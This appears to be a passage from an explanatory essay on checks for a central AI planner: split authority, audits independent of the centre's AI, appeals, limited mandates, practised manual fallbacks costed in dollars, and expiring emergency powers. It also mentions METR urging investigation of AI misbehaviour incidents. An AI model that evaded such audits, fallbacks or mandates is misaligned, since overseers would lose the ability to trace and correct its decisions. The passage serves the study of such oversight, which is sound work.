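| Tested fallback | Breakdown and dependence on the centre | Output during tests |

Separating the powers makes it harder for one person to change A's weight and hide the effect, but it also slows useful changes. If Y becomes the best timetable but three bodies take two weeks to approve it, the firms lose $10,000. They may willingly accept that loss in exchange for a promise they can believe.

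An audit is independent only to the extent that the auditor's methods differ from the centre's. Suppose 10% of the centre's plans are bad. If an auditor with unrelated blind spots misses one in ten of those, only 1% of all plans are bad and get through. An auditor who relies on a copy of the centre's AI might miss nearly all the bad plans. Auditors also need to learn from failures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what drove the misbehaviour and how training contributed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that rules on oversight and audit tend to keep decisions where people can trace them best, which may not be where coordination is most efficient.

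Appeals can reveal what the centre's measures miss. A mechanic can report that nobody has maintained the lifts, even if the objective function counts only pallets. To act on such a complaint without rewriting the whole plan, the centre needs to hold back some slots or money that an optimiser would otherwise use.

A limited mandate lists the decisions the centre may make and ends on a fixed date unless the agents renew it. Zou would keep AI planning within firms, platforms and governments, surrounded by competitive markets. Such limits can rule out large gains when the best plan requires decisions outside them. For example, a centre with authority over firm A but not firm B would miss the profit from building the rail siding and the warehouse together.

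A fallback has to work without the central AI, and people have to practise using it. Suppose the firms run timetable X by hand for one week in 20. Each test costs them $5,000, or $250 a week on average. If the dock would otherwise stand idle whenever the AI failed, running X would save $12,000 for each week of failure. The tests therefore pay for themselves if the AI fails in more than about one week in 48. They also protect the firms against the landlord, because if the firms can go back to earning $12,000 a week without rebuilding anything, he can't charge more than $5,000, half of what he could when they depended on him.

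These safeguards could be too slow when someone is about to release a pathogen. A centre could have the power to stop a listed act at once, but each order should expire after a few days unless a separate body confirms it. The centre would need approval before starting something new or adding to the list. This rule would delay some harmless experiments by a week, and the centre should compensate the laboratories.
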